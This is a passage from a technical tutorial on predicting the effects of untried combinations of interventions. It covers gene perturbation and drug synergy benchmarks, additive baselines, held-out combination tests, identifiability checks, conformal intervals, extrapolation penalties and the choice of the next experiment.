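A metric is poorly calibrated if useless and excellent predictions get nearly the same score. Suppose a perturbation changes 20 of 1,000 genes by one unit each, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for every gene. A perfect prediction would be at a Euclidean distance of about 15.8 from the measurements, and a prediction of no change would be at about 16.4. If the noise were 0.1, the distances would be about 3.2 and 5.5, so the same metric would distinguish the two predictions much more clearly.

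An average can also score well if most perturbations change cells in a similar way, for instance by causing stress. It then predicts the shared change correctly without any information specific to the gene. A score that measures whether predictions distinguish one perturbation from another would reveal this weakness.

In *STRAND* (2026), the linear baseline stayed at the chance level of 5.0 in every cell line on a score for telling perturbations apart, while the paper's deep model scored between 7.11 and 7.23. Giving the linear model a much longer stretch of DNA sequence as input made almost no difference.

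These objections are stronger for unseen single genes than for pairs. In the pair test, the metrics clearly separated the additive rule from the deep models, so they could detect a better prediction. The additive rule also sums the measured effects of the two genes, so its predictions are specific to each pair and don't depend on a change shared by all perturbations. Calibration can't explain why the deep models did worse than the additive rule.

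#### Results from 2026

The newest work is adding structure to the models. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (May 2026) finds that foundation models' representations retain limited information about specific perturbations. Its structured model, PerturbedVAE, beat random forests and two other simple methods. The paper acknowledges that the additive rule is strong for pairs of genes and presents PerturbedVAE as an alternative for cases where additivity fails.

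*Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (August 2026) compares representations from three foundation models with task-specific baselines. It also surveys earlier benchmarks and reports that random representations performed nearly as well as those from foundation models on some tasks.

*How Far Can Linear Go?* (November 2026) describes a linear method for carrying results from one cell line to another, which splits each effect into a part that belongs to the cell line and a part that belongs to the perturbation and stays the same across cell lines. This is the earlier low-rank assumption, with cell lines as the units. The paper also cites a benchmark of the reverse task, in which a model is given the change in a cell and must identify the perturbation that caused it. In that benchmark, GEARS, scGPT and a third model designed to predict effects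 performed close to chance on cell lines they weren't trained on.

The large cell models have not shown a reliable advantage on new combinations. The evidence is narrower than might be expected from the number of benchmarks, because it comes mostly from cancer cell lines and many papers reuse the same few datasets.

### When adding effects is enough

A simple calculation explains much of the variation in these rankings. Suppose single effects are well measured and interactions account for 4% of the variance in outcomes. An additive rule has an error of about 4%. A network that correctly predicts half of the variance from interactions reduces this to 2%, but it also has to relearn the single effects. If its errors on single effects add more than 2%, it has a larger total error than the additive rule, even though it has learned something real about interactions.

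The Norman data fit this description. Every gene in a test pair had its own single-gene experiment, only two genes changed at once, and interactions were fairly uncommon. The earlier DREAM simulation was similar, and boosted trees did well there by adding effects.

Pair data matter more when more actions are combined. Ten drugs form 45 pairs, whose interactions need not cancel out. In the *E. coli* experiment of Katzir and colleagues, 17 pairs were antagonistic by the Bliss standard and only 7 were synergistic. Bliss errors therefore tended to accumulate in one direction as drugs were added, and pair data made a clear difference to the predictions.

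A method can start from the additive prediction and learn only a correction to it. If it learns no correction, it should do no worse than adding. DExtrI has this form, but its error on ALMANAC was 12% higher than the additive network's. The correction has to be close to zero where the data don't support one, and single-drug data don't guarantee this.

A laboratory could reasonably use the additive rule to predict the overall state of a cell under two perturbations, but not to look for synergy, because the rule predicts zero synergy for every pair. The deep models in the Norman test were little help in finding synergy either.

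The antibiotic dose model did better at this. It predicted that, of all combinations of the ten drugs, a mixture of four would be the most synergistic by the Bliss standard, and that mixture was the most synergistic of the 115 that the team measured. It halved growth at half the total dose that Bliss predicted. But three of the four drugs belong to the same family and probably bind the same target, so the Loewe rule suits them better, and by that rule the mixture was only additive.

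## Checking the assumptions and measuring the uncertainty

The drug and gene laboratories could check each prediction because they also measured the combination's effect. An analyst using a fitted model to predict the effect of an untried target regime has no such measurement, but can still check a good deal before relying on the prediction.

### Is the target identifiable?

Before looking at any outcomes, we can check whether our data and assumptions are enough to predict the effect of an untried combination. If we assume a limit on interactions, we run the linear-combination test. For a factor model, we solve for the exponents, and for the product model for sequences, we check the burn-in, the gaps and the variety of the units. If the target combination fails the check, neither more training nor more users will help, and we have to add a regime or an assumption.

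A quick first check is to count the observed combinations. *Balancing Weights for Causal Inference in Observational Factorial Studies* (2023) points out that they can identify all the non-negligible effects only if there are at least as many combinations as effects. A model with ten actions and all pair interactions has 56 coefficients, so 50 combinations can't determine them all. The full test is still needed, because 50 combinations might still determine one particular target, and 60 badly chosen ones might fail to.

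### Holding out whole combinations

The next step is to test the structure on combinations the model has not seen. Many analysts instead hold out a random share of the data, which can be very misleading.

Suppose the service has now tried A with B, and the four averages are 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes. Individual times vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 15 minutes. We compare three models. The first is a lookup table that stores the average for each regime and predicts the mean of the stored averages for a new one. The second adds the effects of A and B, and the third multiplies them. We can test the models by holding out either a random fifth of the users or everyone who received A with B.

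| Model | Squared error, random users held out | Squared error, A with B held out |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 225 | 1,825 |
| Effects add | 250 | 625 |
| Effects multiply | 225 | 225 |

No model can get its error below 225, the variance between users. On the random split, the lookup table does as well as the correct model and better than the additive one, because many users in the training data received the same regime as each test user. When we hold out A with B, the lookup table does worst by far.

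With sequences, we also have to remove near-duplicates from the training data. If nobody has received both A and B, we can test the model on another pair, C and D, but a fair test requires withholding every user who received both C and D, in any order and at any time. Otherwise the model may train on (C, 0, D) and be tested on (0, C, D). The same problem made transformers look so capable on the string tasks.

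#### Matching the test to the target

The review *New methods for drug synergy prediction* (2024) describes several tests for drug pairs and reports that the choice of test greatly affects accuracy. "Leave-triplet-out" removes a pair of drugs in one cell line from the training data but may keep the same pair in other cell lines. "Leave-pair-out" removes the pair in every cell line, and "leave-drug-out" removes at least one of the drugs entirely. Leave-pair-out is the relevant test for a pair that nobody has tried.

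It also matters whether the training data include each drug or gene alone. *StateXDiff* (2026), which presents a model of single-cell drug responses, groups its test pairs by whether training included both drugs individually, one or neither. *PerturbCellRL* (2026) uses two kinds of split for the Norman gene data. One withholds 37 pairs at a time but keeps all their single genes in training. The other withholds 15 pairs along with their single genes, so a model may fail just because it hasn't learned the single-gene effects. Only the split with 37 pairs separately tests whether the model has learned how those effects combine.

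The test should therefore match the cases the model will face, even when a harder test is available. *Pharmacogenomic Knowledge Graph Augmentation for Graph Neural Network-Based Drug-Drug Interaction Prediction* (2026) compares a random split of drug pairs with a split that withholds a fifth of the drugs, and treats the difference in scores as the amount by which the random split overstates generalisation. That is fair if the model will face new drugs, but the random split is the right test if it will face new pairs of familiar drugs. A random split of individual measurements is a different test from a random split of pairs. In *PerturbRx* (2026), such a split has the same 336 drugs in the training and test rows, and the paper cautions that this test mainly measures interpolation.

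We should also confirm that the remaining regimes identify the held-out one. Suppose a model allows interactions between pairs of actions, and we withhold the only regime that contains both B and C. A bad prediction would then not be evidence against the model's structure, because the model could not have learned how B and C interact from the remaining data.

Finally, we must not use the held-out regimes to choose the model. *Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction* (2026) reports such leakage in 23 of the 32 methods it audited. One had a published correlation of 0.745 on unseen drugs, but its code checked the test set after every round of training and kept the version that scored best. To avoid this, we can divide the regimes into three groups and use one for training, one for choosing settings such as the rank, and one for a single final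 test.

### What the data can test

#### Extra regimes

A model can be tested when there are more regimes than it needs to fit its coefficients. With three actions, the pair model has seven coefficients, so an eighth regime provides one check. In the earlier example, the pair model used the other seven averages to predict 19 minutes for all three actions together. Suppose the service runs that combination and observes 20.5 minutes. With 10,000 users per regime, the standard error of the difference is about 0.42 minutes, so a gap of 1.5 is strong evidence of a three-way interaction. With 100 users per regime, the standard error would be 4.2 minutes, so chance could easily produce the same gap, and passing the check would be only weak evidence for the pair model.

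Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues stress that data can be enough to identify a model but not to test it. If each action has its own factor, data from the baseline and the single actions identify every combination, but they can't refute the assumption that the factors are separate. For two actions, that assumption requires p(11) × p(00) / [p(10) × p(01)] to be the same for every value of x, and checking this requires data on both actions taken together.

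#### Conditional independences

Some parts of a factorisation can be tested without any joint regime. In the city example, the factorisation assumes that the toll changes only traffic, and that traffic affects health only through air quality. Health should then be the same with and without the toll on days with equally clean air. If hospitals admit 50 respiratory patients on such days without the toll and 42 with it, the toll must be linked to health in some other way, perhaps because people walk more.

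Passing this test supports the factorisation in the regimes we compared. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues note that we need a further assumption to extend an independence to new regimes. For example, the toll might have no direct effect on health by itself but change how many people wear the free masks.

#### Rank

For a low-rank or product model, we can refit with several ranks and compare their predictions, because models of different rank can fit the known data equally well and still predict different values for the target. In the two-user table, for example, rank one gave 30 minutes and an additive table of rank two gave 25.

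Yu and colleagues suggest that, with regularisation, analysts can choose a fairly high rank without worrying much about its exact value. But a 10-week burn-in can support nine components at most, and beyond that the predictions depend on the regularisation as well as the data. We should therefore repeat the identifiability check for each rank. Even if the predictions agree across ranks, they could all be wrong because they rely on the same rule for combining actions.

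### From an untestable interaction to a range

None of these checks can detect an interaction that appears only in regimes nobody has run. In the original listening example, the prediction is 40 + c minutes, where c is the interaction, and every test on the three known groups gives the same result whatever c is. But if we can bound c, the prediction becomes a range. If c is at most 5 minutes in either direction, average listening under A with B is between 35 and 45 minutes, plus a margin for sampling error.

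The range widens quickly with more actions. Suppose we predict from single effects alone, no pair interaction exceeds 2 minutes, and larger groups add nothing. A combination of k actions contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the error could be as large as 2 minutes for two actions, 20 for five and 90 for ten. If the interactions were independent and averaged zero, they would partly cancel, and the typical error for ten actions would be under 14 minutes. But it is hard to rely on cancellation, because most of the interactions among the ten antibiotics went in the same direction.

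A bound also depends on the scale. If we instead start from the multiplicative prediction of 60 minutes and assume it is off by at most a factor of 1.25, the range is 48 to 75 minutes. This doesn't overlap with the range of 35 to 45 minutes, even though both bounds seem modest. Someone who can't choose between the scales should report both ranges.

*Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015), a review, recommends consulting subject experts and fixing the plausible range before analysing the data. Otherwise, an analyst could keep narrowing the range until the result looked conclusive. We can also work backwards from the decision. Suppose the second promotion is worth its cost only if listening reaches 35 minutes. The plan then fails only if the interaction is below −5, and people who know the promotions can judge whether that is likely.

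### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into an interval. It makes no assumption that the model is correct or that its errors follow a normal distribution. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a 95% interval:

1. Fit the model on some of the users.
2. Predict the outcomes of other users, say 99 of them, and record the size of each error. These are the calibration users.
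3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 95th. In general, with N calibration users, take the one at position 0.95 × (N + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new user, report the model's prediction plus or minus that error.

If the new user comes from the same process as the calibration users, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. Statisticians call the required condition exchangeability, which means that shuffling the users would not change the joint distribution of their errors.

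Yu and colleagues tried this with their first simulator. They generated 50,000 units to fit the model, 2,000 more for calibration and another 2,000 for testing. With a target of 95%, conformal intervals covered 95.30% of the test outcomes, while intervals based on the model's estimate of the noise covered only 57.75%. The latter did not account for errors in the estimated parameters and were calculated as if the noise were normal, but some of the model's errors were very large.

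The improvement is real, but the calibration and test data came from the same simulator, so exchangeability held by design. The 95% coverage is also an average across users, so the intervals could contain the outcomes of 99% of light listeners but only 80% of heavy ones. Each interval applies to one user's outcome, so it is not a confidence interval for the average outcome under a regime.

#### When the next action changes the errors

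In practice, the service wants to predict the effect of its next action, but its calibration errors come from earlier ones. Yu and colleagues assume that a share 1 − ε of the new errors follows the old distribution and the rest follows some other one. They prove that coverage is then at least

1 − α − (1/p_min) × ε/(1 − ε),

where 1 − α is the nominal coverage and p_min is the lowest value of the old errors' density at any calibration error.

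This guarantee can be very weak. Large errors are rare, so p_min is usually small. If p_min is 0.01 and ε is 1%, the formula subtracts more than 100 percentage points. The value of p_min also changes if we measure listening in hours instead of minutes.

A simpler argument from the same assumption gives a more useful bound. The interval covers at least 95% of the errors that follow the old distribution, so overall coverage is at least (1 − ε) × 95%. That is about 94% when ε is 1% and 85.5% when it is 10%. But we can't estimate ε for a combination nobody has received, and it could be as high as 100%.

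For example, suppose errors in the three original listening groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 minutes. The 95% interval for a user who receives A with B is then 40 ± 29 minutes. With the same calibration data, this interval covers only 73% of users if the true average is 60 minutes, and 2% if it is 100.

#### Weighting the errors in a factor model

Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues prove a version for factor models that allows the distribution of the measurements x to change between regimes. We weight each calibration error by the density of that unit's x under the target regime, divided by its density under the regime the unit received. We then take the weighted 95th percentile of the errors. This works because the model assumes that the outcome depends on x in the same way in every regime.

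In the earlier chain of three actions, users were light, medium or heavy listeners. Between regime 010 and the target 111, the share of heavy listeners rises from 20% to a predicted 92%, and the share of light listeners falls from 50% to a predicted 1.76%. If we calibrate on users from 010, each heavy listener gets a weight of 0.92/0.20, or 4.6, and each light listener gets 0.0176/0.50, or about 0.035, roughly 130 times less. The interval then depends mostly on errors for heavy listeners, and 1,000 calibration users provide about as much information as 234 equally weighted ones.

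The theorem assumes the target is identifiable, because we need the target's density to calculate the weights. If two admissible models give different target densities, they give different weights, and we have no data to choose between the resulting intervals. Even if the target is identifiable, errors in estimating the density ratios can lower the coverage, because the guarantee treats those ratios as known.

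#### Calibrating on combinations

With another assumption, we can get an interval for a new combination. Suppose the service draws 20 pairs at random from a list of possible pairs and tests 19 of them. It predicts each pair's average by adding the single effects, using only data on single actions. If the largest of the 19 errors is 6 minutes, there is a 95% probability that the last pair's measured average will be within 6 minutes of its prediction.

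Here the combinations take the place of the users, so the combinations must be exchangeable. The argument fails if the service left a pair untested for a reason related to its effect. For example, doctors may have avoided a drug combination because they expected it to be dangerous.

### How errors grow in a long calculation

Sampling errors grow when a prediction combines many estimates. In the pair model, the weights needed for ten actions turned a standard error of 0.15 minutes into one of 6.7 minutes. Factor models multiply and divide estimates, so the relative errors compound.

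Suppose each estimated density is too high or too low by a factor of 1.1, independently of the others. The table shows the resulting error at one value of x for three earlier formulas. In the worst case, every error pushes the result in the same direction.

| Formula | Densities used, counting repeats | Typical error | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three actions | 3 | × 1.18 | × 1.33 |
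| Triangle of three actions | 7 | × 1.29 | × 1.95 |
| Tree of eight actions | 13 | × 1.48 | × 3.45 |

Rescaling the result so that the probabilities add up to 1 removes only errors that are the same at every x. A near-zero density in the denominator is especially harmful, like a near-zero pivot in a low-rank table.

Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues found that fitting all the factors together by maximum likelihood often worked better than estimating the ratios separately and multiplying them. This is plausible because the joint fit estimates each factor using data from every regime that shares it.

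### Limiting how far the model extrapolates

We may prefer a somewhat biased prediction to one that depends heavily on an assumption. Arbour, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference*, study predictions that are weighted sums of training outcomes. If the weights add up to 1 and none is negative, the prediction stays within the range of those outcomes. With negative weights, it can fall outside that range. For example, the additive rule gives A and B weights of 1 each and the baseline a weight of −1.

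Many methods either forbid negative weights or allow them freely. Arbour and colleagues instead penalise them, by choosing the weights w that minimise

(imbalance)² + λ × Σw² + γ × (total negative weight).

The imbalance is the distance between the target's features and the weighted sum of the training features. The formula here leaves out a factor that makes the penalty larger for units with larger features. With γ = 0, the method extrapolates freely, and as γ grows, it comes closer to forbidding negative weights.

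In the listening example, we can make the baseline's weight less negative and reduce the weights on A and B equally, so the weights still add up to 1. With 100 users per group, the results are as follows.

| Weight on baseline | Predicted minutes | Standard error | Bias if truth is 30 | Bias if truth is 40 | Bias if truth is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 40 | 2.6 | +10 | 0 | −20 |
| −0.5 | 32.5 | 1.8 | +2.5 | −7.5 | −27.5 |
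| 0 | 25 | 1.1 | −5 | −15 | −35 |

Limiting extrapolation always reduces the variance here. It also makes the prediction less dependent on the assumption that effects add, but the weighted training regimes match the target less well. Arbour and colleagues call this a "bias-bias-variance" tradeoff. Some degree of limiting reduces the total bias if the actions partly duplicate each other, but any limit increases it if they reinforce each other.

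Their simulations, which used ten training units and a target outside the range of the data, show the same pattern. Any penalty on extrapolation increased the error when the true function was linear, but a moderate penalty gave the lowest error when the function included squared terms and an interaction.

They recommend testing sensitivity to γ by reporting the prediction for a range of values. They did this for a trial of 1,271 people that compared methadone with buprenorphine for opioid addiction. They wanted to predict the effect on relapse among Hispanic women who had used amphetamines and benzodiazepines, few of whom were in the trial. As γ rose from 0.01 to 10, the estimated effect moved towards zero, and at some settings it changed sign. So the trial gives little basis for choosing between the drugs for these women.

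The same exercise works for combinations of actions, but its results don't bound the true value. In the listening example, the predictions run from 25 to 40 minutes, so a true value of 60 would fall outside that range. The version with no negative weights predicts less listening under A with B than under B alone, so it isn't a neutral choice either.

### Choosing the next regime

If the target isn't identifiable or the range is too wide to be useful, it's usually best to run another experiment. We can compare candidate experiments by adding each one to the training regimes in turn and counting how many targets then pass the identifiability test.

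Suppose there are four actions, and pairs may interact but groups of three or more add no further interaction. The service has tried the baseline, the four single actions and every pair except A with B and C with D. These nine regimes don't determine the coefficients β_AB and β_CD, so we can't predict the other seven regimes.

| Regime added | Regimes that become known | Known in total, out of 16 |
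|---|---|---|
| AB, ABC or ABD | AB, ABC, ABD | 12 |
| CD, ACD or BCD | CD, ACD, BCD | 12 |
| ABCD | ABCD | 10 |

Trying A with B determines β_AB, which makes three regimes known, and trying C with D afterwards gives the rest. Trying all four actions together is less informative because it determines only the sum of the two unknown coefficients, which makes one regime known. With six more actions whose single effects and pair interactions are all known, each count is 64 times as large, so trying A with B makes 192 regimes known and trying all four together makes 64 known.

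Counting the targets that an experiment makes identifiable doesn't measure how well it tests the assumptions. Once the service has tried A with B, running ABC makes no further targets identifiable, but it tests whether the three actions interact as a group. If the service will soon rely on predictions for large combinations, that test may be more useful than trying another missing pair.

For factor models, Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues suggest starting with a set of regimes known to be sufficient and removing regimes one at a time, as long as the equations for the exponents still have a solution. In the earlier square of four actions, this would reduce the 12 regimes required by the junction-tree method to nine.

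#### Randomising the combinations

When there are many actions, it may be impractical to assemble each chosen combination. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler, 2025) analyses a design in which the experimenter sets a probability, called a dosage, for each action. Each unit then receives a random combination. Biologists can do this by exposing a plate of cells to many gene perturbations at once.

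A dosage of one half for every action is provably close to optimal for the first round, whatever the highest order of interaction in the model. All combinations are then equally likely, so the columns for different effects are uncorrelated on average and none is aliased with another. In a simulation with eight actions, no interactions and 64 units, this design had an average squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.14 for a carefully chosen fractional design. The slightly larger error may be acceptable when the experimenter can't assemble specific combinations.

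In later rounds, the experimenter can adapt the dosages to the combinations that units have already received. For each proposed set of dosages, the experimenter computes the matrix of correlations between the model's features, using the past data and the data the new round would add. Each eigenvalue of this matrix measures how much information the data contain about one weighted sum of the coefficients. The experimenter then chooses the dosages that minimise the sum of 1/eigenvalue, which prioritises the weighted sums that the data contain least information about. In the four-action example, the past data contain no information about β_AB or β_CD, so any good choice of dosages would give some units both A and B, and some both C and D.

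Adapting the probabilities helped most when rounds were small. With five actions, no interactions, 16 units per round and a lot of noise, it clearly beat keeping every probability at one half. With 15 actions, pair interactions and 75 units per round, there was hardly any difference between the two methods. When there are enough units, randomising with equal chances already covers the combinations evenly.

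Dosages of one half may be too high in practice. With ten actions, a unit would receive five on average, and Shyamal and colleagues note that some combinations may kill the cells, which leaves nothing to measure. If a unit can receive only two of the ten actions on average, they recommend a dosage of 0.2 for each. They prove that this is nearly optimal when actions don't interact, and their simulations support it for pairwise interactions. At this dosage, any given pair of actions occurs together in 4% of units, compared with 25% at a dosage of one half.

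The theory assumes that the analyst knows the highest order of interaction. In simulations where the true function had interactions of every order and the fitted model left some out, one half still gave the lowest error, but the omitted interactions caused error in the predictions.

This design aims for accurate coefficients overall. If a service cares about only one combination and can safely try it, trying it is usually better. Giving A with B to 100 users would estimate the average with a standard error of 1.5 minutes, which is easily small enough to distinguish 40 minutes from 60.
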